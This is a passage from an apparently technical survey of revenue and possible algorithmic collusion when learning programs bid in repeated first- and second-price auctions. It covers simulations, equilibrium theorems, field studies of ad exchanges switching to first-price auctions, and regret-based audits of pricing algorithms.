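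*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) reports a failure that affects the second-price auction in particular. Two programs with fixed values bid repeatedly for an item. Each uses multiplicative weights, a no-regret algorithm with full feedback. It keeps a weight for every possible bid and chooses each bid with probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, it multiplies each weight by an amount that depends on what that bid would have earned.

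Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5, bids are multiples of 0.1, and no program may bid above its value. After each auction, each program multiplies the weight on every bid by e^(0.01u), where u is the profit that bid would have earned. At first all weights are equal, so the low-value program bids 0.5 about one time in six. When it does, any bid of 0.6 or more would earn the high-value program 0.5, while any bid below 0.5 would earn it nothing. The weights on the higher bids therefore grow by 0.5% relative to the lower ones. After 1,000 such auctions, the higher bids are about 150 times as likely as the lower ones.

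From then on, the high-value program almost always wins. The low-value program would earn zero with any allowed bid, so its weights stop changing. It has had little time to learn that high bids are better, so it keeps bidding anywhere between 0 and 0.5, with a mild preference for the top of the range. These bids set the price, and in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation with these two values, the winner paid about 0.27 on average, compared with 0.5 if both had bid truthfully.

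The seller loses 46% of its revenue, yet the relative utility loss is zero. The winner could not pay less by bidding differently, and the loser could not profitably outbid the winner. The outcome is an equilibrium of the second-price auction with known values, though not the truthful one. Calling it collusion would be odd, because the bidder that keeps the price low does not benefit from doing so.

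In a first-price auction, the same two programs ended close to the competitive outcome, with the high-value program winning at a price of about 0.5. The winner profits from lowering its bid, but when it bids below 0.5, the other program gets feedback that a higher bid would have won. This feedback keeps the loser learning, which stops the price from falling further. The same incentive to bid less lowered bids in the 2022 Q-learning experiment, where the programs lacked this feedback.

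The second-price failure also gives advertisers a reason to misreport their values to their own software. Suppose an advertiser with value 0.4 faces a rival with value 0.5. If both report truthfully, the first advertiser always loses. If it reports 1 instead, its program wins every time and pays about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13. Kolumbus and Nisan find that the higher-reporting advertiser does best by exaggerating as much as possible, provided that the rival reports less than about twice that advertiser's true value. They also show that advertisers in the first-price auction gain nothing in the long run by misreporting.

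They expect a smaller revenue loss in practice, where many advertisers compete and their values vary, though they add that it may still not be small. In the private-value simulations described earlier, second-price revenue stayed close to equilibrium, which supports the expectation of a smaller loss. Values changed in every auction in those simulations, so each program sometimes had the highest value and sometimes a lower one, and it kept learning about its bids.

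### Repairing the auction with random allocation

Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, prove that the problem can arise in any truthful auction that always gives the item to the same bidder for the same bids, not just in the second-price auction. They also show that if the losing program learns much faster than the winner, it has time to learn to bid its value before the winner shuts it out. If it learns at the same speed or more slowly, it keeps underbidding however long the auctions continue. A reserve price doesn't solve this, because both values will sometimes be above it.

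Their solution is to give the losing program something to learn from. In their "staircase auction," the seller picks one of the two bidders by coin toss and gives that bidder the item with probability equal to its bid. The seller can do this by offering the chosen bidder a random price between 0 and 1 and completing the sale if the price is below its bid. Under this payment rule, the bid affects only which prices the bidder accepts, so the best bid is its true value.

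With this rule, a bidder with value v who bids b expects a profit of vb/2 − b²/4. A bidder with value 0.5 expects 0.0625 from bidding 0.5, 0.06 from bidding 0.4 and 0 from bidding 0. These differences are small, but they occur in every auction, whatever the rival bids, so a program with full feedback eventually learns to bid truthfully.

A seller can therefore run the second-price auction most of the time and the staircase auction occasionally. With values of 1 and 0.5 and truthful bids, the staircase auction raises only 0.3125, because it sometimes sells to the lower bidder or not at all. If the seller uses it 2% of the time, average revenue is 0.496 once both programs have learned, compared with 0.27 for the second-price auction alone.

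Using the staircase auction more often speeds up learning but costs more revenue once the programs have learned. Aggarwal and colleagues show that if the seller must use one fixed mixture throughout, its total loss compared with truthful second-price bidding grows at best roughly like T^(3/4), where T is the number of auctions. If the seller uses only the staircase auction at first and then switches permanently to the second-price auction, the loss grows roughly like √T. For a million auctions, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000, although the actual losses also depend on the size of the bid grid. The switch works because a losing program's weights stop changing, so the program keeps the truthful bids it learned in the staircase auction instead of careless ones. The seller has to fix the switching date in advance so that the programs' bids cannot influence it.

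These proofs apply to programs that see what every bid would have earned and never bid above their value. Programs that learn only from their own wins and losses would get much less information from each random allocation and would probably take longer to learn.

### Auctions for several advertising slots

Search engines sell several advertising positions at once, and higher positions get more clicks. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024) simulated the two main payment rules for these auctions, both of which rank advertisers by their bid per click.

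- In the generalised second-price (GSP) auction, each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click.
- In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, each advertiser pays for the clicks that its presence costs the advertisers below it, valued at their bids.

Suppose four positions get 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks, and five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Under VCG, truthful bidding is optimal. The top advertiser pays 4×10 + 3×5 + 2×3 + 1×2 = 63, which is the value the others would gain by each moving up one position if it were absent. The next three pay 23, 8 and 2, for a total of 96.

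Truthful bidding isn't generally optimal under GSP, which has many equilibria. Decarolis and colleagues use the lowest-revenue equilibrium in which no advertiser would rather have the position above at the price its occupant pays. In the example, the second to fifth advertisers bid 3.15, 2.30, 1.60 and 1, and the seller again earns 96.

The simulated advertisers had fixed, unequal values, and their programs could remember past auctions. One type used Q-learning, and the other used a neural network that calculated what alternative bids would have earned. Bids tended to be low under both payment rules. Under GSP, most advertisers bid less than in the benchmark, and revenue was always below the benchmark when the programs had more accurate information. Under VCG, advertisers bid less than their values, and revenue was similar to or lower than under GSP.

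But a result below the GSP benchmark is weak evidence of collusion. In the example, bids of 5, 2, 1.2, 1 and 0 are also an equilibrium, because no advertiser could gain by changing its own bid. The third advertiser earns 5×(3 − 1) = 10, and would also earn 10×(3 − 2) = 10 by outbidding the second. Revenue is only 57, 41% below the benchmark, without any threat or agreement. The low VCG bids could have a cause similar to that in the two-bidder second-price auction, since advertisers with stable low values may rarely learn what a higher bid would earn.

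Bidding through a shared intermediary lowered revenue further, especially with neural networks. Adding a bidder that did not bid strategically led to the efficient allocation in every run, though this does not show that bids became truthful.

### Which combinations have evidence?

The table lists the findings for each type of program under the two payment rules. "None" means that no study discussed so far tested that combination.

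| Program and setting | Profit maximisers | ROI maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, known values, little exploration | Second-price far higher, 0.95 against 0.24 | None |
| Q-learning, known values, heavy exploration | About equal, 0.81 and 0.82 | None |
| Q-learning, changing values | Second-price higher with signals, 0.49 against 0.43 | First-price revenue 18% above equilibrium |
| Epsilon-greedy, Exp3 and Thompson sampling, private values | About equal, both near equilibrium | Second-price higher, as in equilibrium |
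| LinUCB and contextual Thompson sampling, signals | Second-price higher by 0.10 and 0.05 | None |
| Multiplicative weights, fixed unequal values | First-price higher, about 0.50 against 0.27 | None |
| Budget pacing | First-price higher, but bidders do not shade | None |
| Programs with memory, several slots | GSP and VCG both low, first-price untested | None |
| Language models, known values | First-price low with one set of instructions, second-price untested | None |

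The table's ROI column is nearly empty, although ROI maximisers are the bidders for whom the payment rule matters even in equilibrium. The table leaves out value maximisers. The only evidence on them comes from budget pacing, where the two payment rules raised almost the same revenue.

The multiplicative-weights result should carry over to ROI maximisers in second-price auctions, because a program that always loses earns a return of zero whatever it bids. When the same advertiser wins every time, the ROI gap between the payment rules would then be smaller than the equilibrium formulas predict, or could reverse. Random price offers should still work, since an ROI maximiser wants to accept exactly the prices below its value. Nobody has yet tested either prediction in these experiments.

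## What do theorems about learning rule out?

Simulations test particular programs and settings, and changing one setting, such as the starting scores, can reverse the result. A theorem can cover every program that has a given property. Most theorems about repeated auctions assume no regret, meaning that in the long run no single fixed bid would have earned the program more than the bids it made. No regret alone does not rule out low revenue in first-price auctions. The theorems that do rule it out assume stronger properties, and the Q-learning programs that bid low have none of them.

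### From no regret to equilibrium

Suppose a record of many auctions has one row per auction, listing every bidder's bid. Drawing a row at random gives the bidders' average joint play, a probability distribution that keeps track of which bids occurred together. If every bidder's regret goes to zero, the average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is the loosest of three kinds of equilibrium for bidders with fixed, known values:

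- In a Nash equilibrium, bidders choose their bids independently, and none gains by changing its own.
- In a correlated equilibrium, the bids may be linked, as if a coordinator drew a combination at random and privately told each bidder which bid to make. No bidder gains by replacing any bid it hears with another.
- In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each bidder must decide before hearing its bid whether to follow the coordinator or always make one fixed bid instead. No fixed bid earns more than following.

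Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The bids of learning programs can become correlated even without a coordinator, because the programs react to the same auctions.

For example, suppose two bidders both value an item at 1 and can bid 0, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, with a coin toss for ties. Half the time both bid 0, and the other half both bid 0.50, so each earns 0.375 on average. A bidder who always bid 0.25 or 0.50 instead would also earn 0.375, and one who always bid 0 or 0.75 would earn 0.25. No fixed bid does better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The seller gets 0.25 on average, although the only equilibria in which both bidders always make the same bid are at 0.50 and 0.75.

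It is not a correlated equilibrium. A bidder told to bid 0 knows its rival will bid 0 too, so it could bid 0.25, win for certain and earn 0.75 instead of 0.50.

### How low can revenue go?

Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) show in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* that in a first-price auction with known values and continuous bids, revenue is at least the second-highest value in every correlated equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, it can be as low as 1 − 2/e of that value, or about 26%.

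The proof for correlated equilibria starts from the lowest prices at which the item ever sells. If these are below the second-highest value, one of the two highest-value bidders wins at most half of those cheap sales. By raising only its lowest bids by a tiny amount, that bidder could win all of them at almost the same price, so the original pattern was not an equilibrium. The argument fails for coarse equilibria because there the bidder can only switch to a single bid for every auction, including those where the price is high.

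In Feldman and colleagues' worst case, two bidders both value the item at 1, and in each auction they make the same randomly drawn bid. The probability that this bid is at most *b* is 0.368/(1 − *b*), for *b* between 0 and 0.632, so both bid 0 in 37% of auctions. A bidder who instead always bid *b* would win whenever the rival's bid was lower, and would earn (1 − *b*) × 0.368/(1 − *b*) = 0.368 on average for any *b* in that range. A bidder who makes the shared random bid also earns 0.368 on average, because the price averages 0.264 and each bidder wins half the time.

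Revenue cannot fall further because frequent low prices make a fixed bid attractive. If a bidder who values the item at 1 earns α per auction, the price can be *b* or less in at most a share α/(1 − *b*) of auctions. Otherwise, the bidder would earn more than α by always bidding slightly more than *b*. With *n* bidders who all value the item at 1, the same reasoning gives a minimum revenue of 1 − *n*/e^(*n*−1), which is 59% of the value with three bidders, 80% with four and 91% with five. When the highest value is much larger than the second-highest, the minimum approaches the second-highest value.

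Programs that reach the 26% outcome are easy to write. Two programs could follow a shared timetable of bids with the right frequencies, and each could switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if the other departed from it. Both would have no regret, but they would be carrying out an agreement. Without an agreement, the bids would have to rise and fall together as a by-product of learning. That is possible in principle, since no-regret learning can cycle in many games, but the construction does not show that ordinary algorithms do this in auctions.

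### Zero regret with a positive utility loss

Regret and relative utility loss both compare a bidder's profit with the best it could have earned, but they can give different results. In the example with four possible bids, neither bidder has any regret. The method described earlier rebuilds each bidder's strategy from that bidder's own record, so its result would show that each bids 0 half the time and 0.50 half the time, but not that they do so together.

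If the bidders made these choices independently, each would earn 0.3125 instead of 0.375. A best response would still earn 0.375, because its payoff depends only on how often the rival makes each bid. The relative utility loss is therefore 17%, even though the regret is zero. The rebuilt strategies also imply revenue of 0.375, while the seller received 0.25. In Feldman and colleagues' worst case, the loss is 18%, and the rebuilt strategies imply revenue of 0.40, compared with actual revenue of 0.264.

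A large loss therefore does not prove that a learner could have earned more with a fixed bid. To check, a researcher can compute the regret by comparing the bidder's actual profit in the auctions with the profit from the same best response. If the loss is positive but the regret is close to zero, the bids probably moved together, which is not visible from each bidder's strategy separately.

### Learners that judge every bid on its full record

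Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, study a narrower class of programs. A mean-based algorithm rarely makes a bid if another bid would have earned clearly more on average against the rivals' actual bids in all past auctions. The limit on how often it can make such a bid and the profit gap that counts as "clearly more" both shrink toward zero over time. Multiplicative weights with a suitably decreasing learning rate is one example.

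A mean-based learner would abandon the pattern in the four-bid example. Against a rival who bids 0 half the time and 0.50 half the time, a bid of 0 earns 0.25 on average and a bid of 0.25 earns 0.375, so the learner would stop bidding 0. It would do so even though its own bids of 0 had earned 0.50 on average, because they earned that much only when the rival was also bidding 0.

The theorem covers first-price auctions in which each bidder has a fixed value and always bids below it. The outcome depends on how many bidders share the highest value. Suppose the highest value is 1 and bids are multiples of 0.05.

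- With three or more such bidders, all of them eventually bid 0.95.
- With two, both bid 0.95 in almost every auction or both bid 0.90 in almost every auction. These are the two equilibria of the original Q-learning experiment.
- With one, the bids may never settle on an equilibrium.

In the example with one top bidder, the seller receives the second-highest value in every auction even though the bids are not in equilibrium. Three bidders value the item at 10, 7 and 7, and each always makes the bid with the best average payoff so far. The top bidder bids 7 every time, while the others keep switching between 6 and 1. When both of the others bid 1, the top bidder pays far more than it needs to, so it would do better with a lower bid.

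The proof eliminates bids from the bottom up. Take two bidders whose value is 20 steps of the bid grid, and let P(0) and P(1) be the shares of past auctions in which the rival bid 0 and 1. A bid of 1 would have earned 9·P(0) + 9.5·P(1) more on average than a bid of 0. This difference is never negative, and when it is small because the rival rarely bids 0 or 1, higher bids earn much more than a bid of 0. Both programs therefore stop bidding 0, and the same comparison then eliminates 1, 2, and so on. The process can stop at 18 (0.90), the lower of the two equilibria.

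This result gives little information about speed. For two bidders and 20 steps, the proof allows at least 320 times as long for eliminating each bid as the total time before it. The 17 stages then add up to more than 10^42 auctions. Real programs may be much faster, but Deng and colleagues do not know the actual rate.

### The 2026 revenue guarantees

Two papers from 2026 drop the condition on the number of top bidders. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) studies online gradient ascent, in which each program keeps a probability for every bid. After each auction, the program raises the probabilities of bids that would have earned more against the rivals' current probabilities, then adjusts all the probabilities so they sum to 1.

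If the two bidders with the highest values learn this way, long-run average revenue is at least the second-highest value minus two steps of the bid grid. With two values of 1 and steps of 0.05, this lower bound is 0.90. The other bidders can bid anything below their values. If the highest value exceeds the second-highest by more than two steps, average revenue converges to the second-highest value.

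The proof also eliminates the lowest bids one at a time, but the argument for mean-based learners doesn't work here because, in some games, gradient ascent keeps playing a strategy that is worse than another whatever the rivals do. Ahunbay and colleagues construct a quantity from the two bidders' probabilities that tends to rise as long as the top bidder makes the lowest remaining bid. The quantity has an upper limit, so it can't keep rising, and the frequency of that bid must fall to zero.

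Ipsen and Skoulakis study no-swap-regret learners, whose average joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, not just a coarse one. They set up a linear program for the lowest revenue that any joint distribution of bids can produce if no bidder can gain more than a small amount ε by replacing bids. In the dual, any suitable set of weights on the "no gain" conditions gives a lower bound on revenue, and they found weights that give a good bound.

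If bids range from 0 to 1 in *k* equal steps, revenue is at least the second-highest value minus 3/*k* and an error proportional to ε*k*². With steps of 0.05 and two bidders who each value the item at 1, revenue is at least 0.85 once the error is negligible.

Their theorem also limits how long this takes. With a standard no-swap-regret algorithm, the number of auctions needed to bring the error to about ε grows like *k*⁵/ε². For *k* = 20 and ε = 0.05, that is about 1.3 billion auctions before constant factors. With two bidders who both use certain newer algorithms, the corresponding figure is about 16,000. Earlier methods gave a bound that grew faster than any power of *k*.

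### Private values bring back the gap

All the guarantees above assume that each bidder's value is fixed. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, let values change from auction to auction. In a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium, for each value it might have, a bidder cannot gain on average by always making the same bid when it has that value. No-regret learners reach this kind of equilibrium if they judge each bid by its expected profit over the rivals' possible values.

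Ahunbay and Bichler prove that the ordinary Bayes-Nash equilibrium is the only equilibrium if all bidders use the same strategy at any given time and that strategy is smooth and always assigns higher bids to higher values. The strategy may change from auction to auction. In the proof, they consider only one deviation for each value, switching to the equilibrium bid, and add up the gains with carefully chosen weights.

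For two bidders with uniformly distributed values who both bid *a* times their value, the weighted gains are (*a* − ½)²/6 if *a* is at most ½, and (*a* − ½)²/(12*a*) if *a* is higher. They are positive for every *a* except ½, the equilibrium. If the bidders changed *a* over time, the average would still be positive, so some bidder would have regret.

The proof breaks down if bidders with different values can make the same bid, which economists call pooling. Suppose two bidders always bid 0, whatever their values. A bidder with value *v* then wins half the time and earns *v*/2 on average. Whether it would earn more from its equilibrium bid, which would always win, depends on the distribution of values:

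| Probability of a value below *v* | Equilibrium bid | Profit from staying in the pool | Profit from switching to the equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*v* (low values more common) | *v*/3 | *v*/2 | 2*v*/3 |
| *v* (evenly spread) | *v*/2 | *v*/2 | *v*/2 |
| *v*² (high values more common) | 2*v*/3 | *v*/2 | *v*/3 |

When low values are more common, bidders profit by switching, so the pool cannot be sustained, and Ahunbay and Bichler show that uniqueness holds even if the strategy has flat sections. When high values are more common, switching is not profitable. Always bidding 0 is still not an equilibrium, because a tiny bid would win every time, but Ahunbay and Bichler construct coarse equilibria in which bidders with high values sometimes pool at a low price. No regret therefore cannot rule out collusive outcomes in private-value auctions without further assumptions. Bell-shaped distributions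 also fail the condition for uniqueness.

Evenly spread values are on the borderline, and most of the private-value simulations used them. Ahunbay and Bichler's calculations for two bidders suggest that coarse equilibria approach the ordinary one in this case. With 21 possible values, both bidders bid 0 in only one auction out of 43 in the coarse equilibrium furthest from the ordinary one, and the distance shrank as the grid became finer. When they required no swap regret, the distance shrank for every distribution they tried.

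The requirement that strategies always increase is hard to meet in practice, and Ahunbay and Bichler know of no algorithm that guarantees it. They also cite a convergence theorem by Feng and colleagues for two mean-based bidders with evenly spread values, but the theorem requires a long initial period of random bidding.

### Why the theorems do not cover the low-bidding programs

The Q-learning programs that bid low fail even the weakest condition. In a run where both end up bidding 0.30, for example, either could have earned far more by always bidding 0.35. The average revenue of 0.24 is also too low for no-regret bidders, because no coarse correlated equilibrium on that experiment's grid gives the seller less than 0.27.

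The programs are not mean-based either, because they update only the score of the bid they made, give recent results more weight than old ones, and add expected future profits to each score. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the programs see the lowest winning bid, the first of these reasons no longer applied, and bids rose to about 0.90, one of the two outcomes that the mean-based theorem allows.

UCB1, the other algorithm that bid low against itself, never randomises. Deng and colleagues point out that only randomised algorithms can guarantee no regret against every possible sequence of rival bids, so the theorems don't cover UCB1 either.

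The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The epsilon-greedy programs in the private-value experiment averaged each bid's profit only over the auctions in which they had made that bid, and they never stopped exploring, so they do not fit the definition of mean-based learning. Their bids still came close to equilibrium.

The theorems also don't cover programs that keep bids low because they predict retaliation against higher bids. Such programs have high regret, so the no-regret condition rules out this form of collusion only by assumption.

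### Do any of these results apply to ROI maximisers?

None of the results above covers ROI utility, because they all define utility as value minus price. Ahunbay and colleagues mention research on learning by bidders with ROI constraints, but that research concerns how much value the auction creates, not whether revenue reaches a competitive level.

Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if two mean-based profit maximisers compete in a first-price auction and their play settles on one distribution, the bidder with the higher value bids close to the lower value. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends this theorem to other types of automated bidder and adds a reserve price, but it still requires fixed values and play that settles.

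The elimination argument can fail for ROI maximisers. As shown earlier, when bids are multiples of 0.05 and the reserve is 0.05, it is an equilibrium for two of them to bid the reserve. The lowest bid therefore survives and the elimination never starts. No theorem about learning could exclude this outcome without further assumptions. With three bidders who value the item at 1, a tie at 0.05 gives each an average ROI of 6.3, while bidding 0.10 gives 9, so a bidder gains by raising its bid. The same is true of two bidders tied at a reserve of 0.10. The argument would probably work in those cases, but it would need a full proof.

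The minimum revenue from no-regret bidders is also much lower when they maximise ROI instead of profit. With continuous bids and a reserve of 0.05, Feldman and colleagues' construction gives revenue of 0.30 for two profit maximisers with value 1, and the equivalent construction for ROI maximisers gives 0.07. The ROI maximisers both bid the reserve in 37% of auctions and never bid more than 0.125, and neither could earn a higher average ROI with any fixed bid.

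With private values, Ahunbay and Bichler's proof would fail for ROI maximisers even when values are evenly spread. If two of them always bid the reserve price of 0.05, a bidder with value 1 has an average ROI of 9.5, and switching to its equilibrium bid of 0.250 would lower that to 3. Simulated ROI maximisers have come close to equilibrium, but none of these theorems guarantees that they will.

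## Can low revenue in a real auction market show collusion?

Low revenue alone cannot show collusion, because an observer usually does not know what the items were worth to the bidders or what the bidders were trying to maximise. The question arose in display advertising, where exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions around 2019. Field studies of that switch suggest that many bidders paid too much in the first weeks, which is the opposite of what colluding buyers would do.

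### Why the exchanges switched

Publishers, the websites that sell advertising space, often found that the runner-up had bid far less than the winner. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) reports differences of up to 70%. Under the second-price rule, the winning advertiser kept that difference. Sellers tried to capture some of it with reserve prices that software adjusted in real time. Advertisers suspected that some sellers set the reserve just below the highest bid after seeing the bids, which would make a second-price auction almost a first-price auction.

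Header bidding added to the confusion. In this practice, a publisher collects first-price bids from several intermediaries, each of which has held its own auction, and then compares them with the bids on an exchange. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* describes how sellers also used the result of one auction as the reserve price in the next. Advertisers therefore had to bid under first- and second-price rules at once. Google, whose exchange controls about half of the market worldwide, announced its switch to first-price auctions in March 2019 and presented the change as simpler for advertisers.

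### Bidders shaded too little at first

Goke and colleagues used daily records from the exchange Xandr, which show how many advertisements each publisher sold to each bidder and the total price. Publishers switched from second-price auctions in four batches, so the researchers could compare each batch with publishers that still used them. They subtracted the comparison group's price change from the switching group's to remove movements common to the whole market. In a second analysis, they weighted the comparison publishers so that their earlier prices moved in parallel with the switching publishers' prices.

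| Switch | Publishers | Price jump, simple comparison | Price jump, weighted comparison | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | Still higher after about two months |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | Mostly gone after about two months |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | Gone after one to four months, depending on the method |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | None detectable | Gone after about a month in the simple comparison |

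If every bidder had immediately moved to the first-price equilibrium, the price would have settled at its new level right away. Goke and colleagues interpret a price jump that fades as a sign that some bidders at first kept bidding close to their values and then learned to bid less. In three of the four switches, the jump was smaller for advertisers who used the exchange's own bidding software than for other advertisers.

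These are prices per advertisement sold, and revenue can fall when they rise. In the month after the September 2019 switch, the average price at the switching publishers rose by 21%, but they sold 43% fewer advertisements and their revenue fell by 31%. The comparison publishers' revenue rose by 29% over the same period. A seller looking only at revenue could have suspected collusion even though winning bidders were paying more per advertisement on average. Revenue equivalence concerns how much the publishers earned per advertisement offered, which the records do not show because they omit unsold advertisements and reserve prices.

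*Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) studied a large American website whose platform switched in early 2019. The website's prices and revenue also rose and returned to the predicted second-price level after about five weeks. The paper then examined 19 million individual bids by four large bidders for 11 long-running advertisements, from one month before the switch to three months after. These bids fell by only about 5% on average, and the price per advertisement shown rose by about 35%.

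To judge whether 5% was enough, the researchers compared each bidder's values before and after the switch. They took bids made before the switch as values, since truthful bidding is optimal in a second-price auction. For bids made after the switch, they assumed only that a bidder prefers the bid it made to any lower bid. Suppose a bid of 50 cents wins 10% of auctions and a bid of 40 cents would win 6%. The bidder prefers 50 cents only if 0.10 × (v − 50) exceeds 0.06 × (v − 40), so its value v must be above 65 cents. If it bid 50 cents for the same advertisement before the switch, it now bids as if the space had become at least 30% more valuable.

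That is about the average that Alcobendas and Zeithammer found, and it did not decline over the three months. At the end, bidders still shaded too little on about three quarters of the advertisements. The result does not depend on assuming that bidders maximise profit. An ROI maximiser in the example would need a value above 80 cents to prefer the 50-cent bid, and the same algebra always gives ROI maximisers a higher minimum value than profit maximisers.

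Both studies cover only the first months after a switch, when bidders were still adapting, so they give little evidence about what programs learn over years. Alcobendas and Zeithammer also warn that their 11 advertisements do not represent the whole market. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner note that some exchanges reported significant revenue losses after switching, but changes in the economy and shifts in demand between exchanges make the cause hard to isolate.

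### The same bids fit several explanations

Suppose an exchange runs first-price auctions with a negligible reserve and three bidders, whose bids are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 0.50. The seller's revenue is the highest bid, which averages 0.375. A bid of *b* beats both rivals with probability (2*b*)², or 4*b*².

A profit maximiser with value *v* chooses *b* to maximise 4*b*²(*v* − *b*), so it bids two thirds of its value. An ROI maximiser maximises 4*b*²(*v*/*b* − 1), which is 4*b*(*v* − *b*), so it bids half its value. A bid of 0.40 therefore implies a value of 0.60 if the bidder maximises profit and 0.80 if it maximises ROI. In general, let G(*b*) be the probability that a bid of *b* wins, and g(*b*) the rate at which this probability rises with the bid. The implied value is

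- for a profit maximiser, *b* + G(*b*)/g(*b*);
- for an ROI maximiser, *b*/(1 − G(*b*)/(*b*·g(*b*))).

Bidders with a budget can also bid the same as a cartel. If three bidders with values up to 1 each bid half their value, they might be profit maximisers who agreed to do so. They might instead want as much total value as possible from a budget of 0.125 each per auction, which these bids spend exactly.

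| Explanation | Values run up to | First-price bids run up to | Second-price bids would run up to | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing profit maximisers | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Competing ROI maximisers | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cartel of profit maximisers, formed after the switch | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Value maximisers pacing a budget | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

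First-price bids alone cannot distinguish these explanations, however many are collected. Records from before the switch help only partly. If second-price bids ranged up to 1 and revenue fell by 25% after the switch, the bidders could be ROI maximisers or a cartel. If second-price bids ranged up to 0.75 and revenue stayed the same, they could be profit maximisers or bidders with budgets, because a bidder with a budget would have scaled its values by 0.75 under the second-price rule.

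Bids can sometimes rule out the ROI explanation. An ROI maximiser raises its bid only if its chance of winning grows by a larger percentage than the bid does. If 40 cents wins 8% of auctions and 50 cents wins 10%, the bid and the chance of winning both rise by 25%, so 40 cents is the better bid for an ROI maximiser, whatever the item is worth to it. A bidder that keeps bidding 50 cents either is not maximising ROI in each auction or has not learned to.

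### Inferring values from low regret

The formulas above assume that each bidder plays a best response to its rivals, which a program that is still learning may not do. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) make the weaker assumption that the bidder's regret is small. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, call the result a "rationalizable set", which contains every combination of value and regret that fits the data.

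For example, suppose a bidder always bids 0.40 for similar items and wins half the auctions. From the rivals' bids, the researcher calculates that 0.30 would have won 30% and 0.50 would have won 60%. If the item is worth *v* to the bidder, a bid of 0.40 earns an average of 0.5(*v* − 0.40) per auction, compared with 0.3(*v* − 0.30) from the lower bid and 0.6(*v* − 0.50) from the higher one. Among these three bids, 0.40 is the most profitable for any value between 0.55 and 1. If the researcher allows a regret of 0.01 per auction, the range of possible values widens to 0.50–1.10.

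The method gives a range of values without requiring the market to be in equilibrium, but it assumes that the bidder is doing nearly as well as it can. If the item is really worth 1.50 to this bidder, its regret is 0.05 per auction. The bids alone do not reveal this, so a researcher using the method would infer a value of at most 1.10 and conclude that the bidder is learning well. If the researcher instead assumes that the bidder maximises ROI, every value above 0.80, including 1.50, fits the bids with no regret.

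The Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner article cites this work and a 2021 study by Noti and Syrgkanis as evidence that bids in large auction datasets are consistent with no-regret learning. That supports using learning models for real bidders, but it is weak evidence against collusion when the researcher infers bidders' values from the same bids. Even when the values are known, no-regret bidders can produce low revenue in some coarse correlated equilibria.

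### Auditing algorithms by their regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose making regret a legal test. Their audit covers sellers that set prices by algorithm, so the unknown quantity is the seller's cost instead of a bidder's value. It works as follows:

1. The seller's program logs each price it posts, how much it sells, and the probability with which it chose each price.
2. The auditor estimates what other prices would have earned, dividing each result by the probability of the price that produced it, as Exp3 does.
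3. For every cost in a plausible range, the auditor calculates the swap regret, which is the most the seller could have gained by consistently replacing some of its prices with others.
4. The seller passes if this regret is below a threshold for at least one plausible cost.

The auditor needs neither the source code nor the rivals' data, and a seller can pass the audit whatever its rivals do. Hartline and colleagues use swap regret because ordinary regret misses some collusion. In their example, one seller always charges 0.66. The second seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would earn the second seller more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, so it has swap regret.

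The first version of the audit required pricing programs to try every price with some probability. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) dropped this condition in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. If a seller never posts a particular price, their auditor assumes the highest regret that the data allow, and the seller has to show that its regret is low even under that assumption. They also proved that one seller can steer a rival that uses a mean-based algorithm into prices above the competitive level while both have vanishing ordinary regret. This strengthens the case for swap regret.

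A more serious problem in their simulations is that a seller pricing above equilibrium can pass the audit if the auditor is unsure of its cost. Two Q-learning sellers, with settings much like those in the original auction experiment, usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest-profit equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost of 0.1, but at about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

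The same thing would happen with bidders. Suppose two Q-learning programs can bid only in steps of 0.05, and both bid 0.30 for an item worth 1. Each has a regret of 0.30, because it could win every auction instead of half of them by bidding 0.35. But if the auditor thinks the item might be worth only 0.40, each program earns 0.05 on average at that value and would still earn 0.05 by bidding 0.35. Their regret is then zero, so they pass the audit even though this is the most-studied case of bid suppression.

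Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers could collude by acting as if their costs were higher, and argue that regulators already face this problem with human sellers. The 2025 paper suggests investigating each market to narrow the range of plausible costs. A footnote adds that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter. The equivalent for bidding software would be a log of the values that customers enter, which would be more useful than any refinement of the regret estimate.

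### Is low regret proof of competition?

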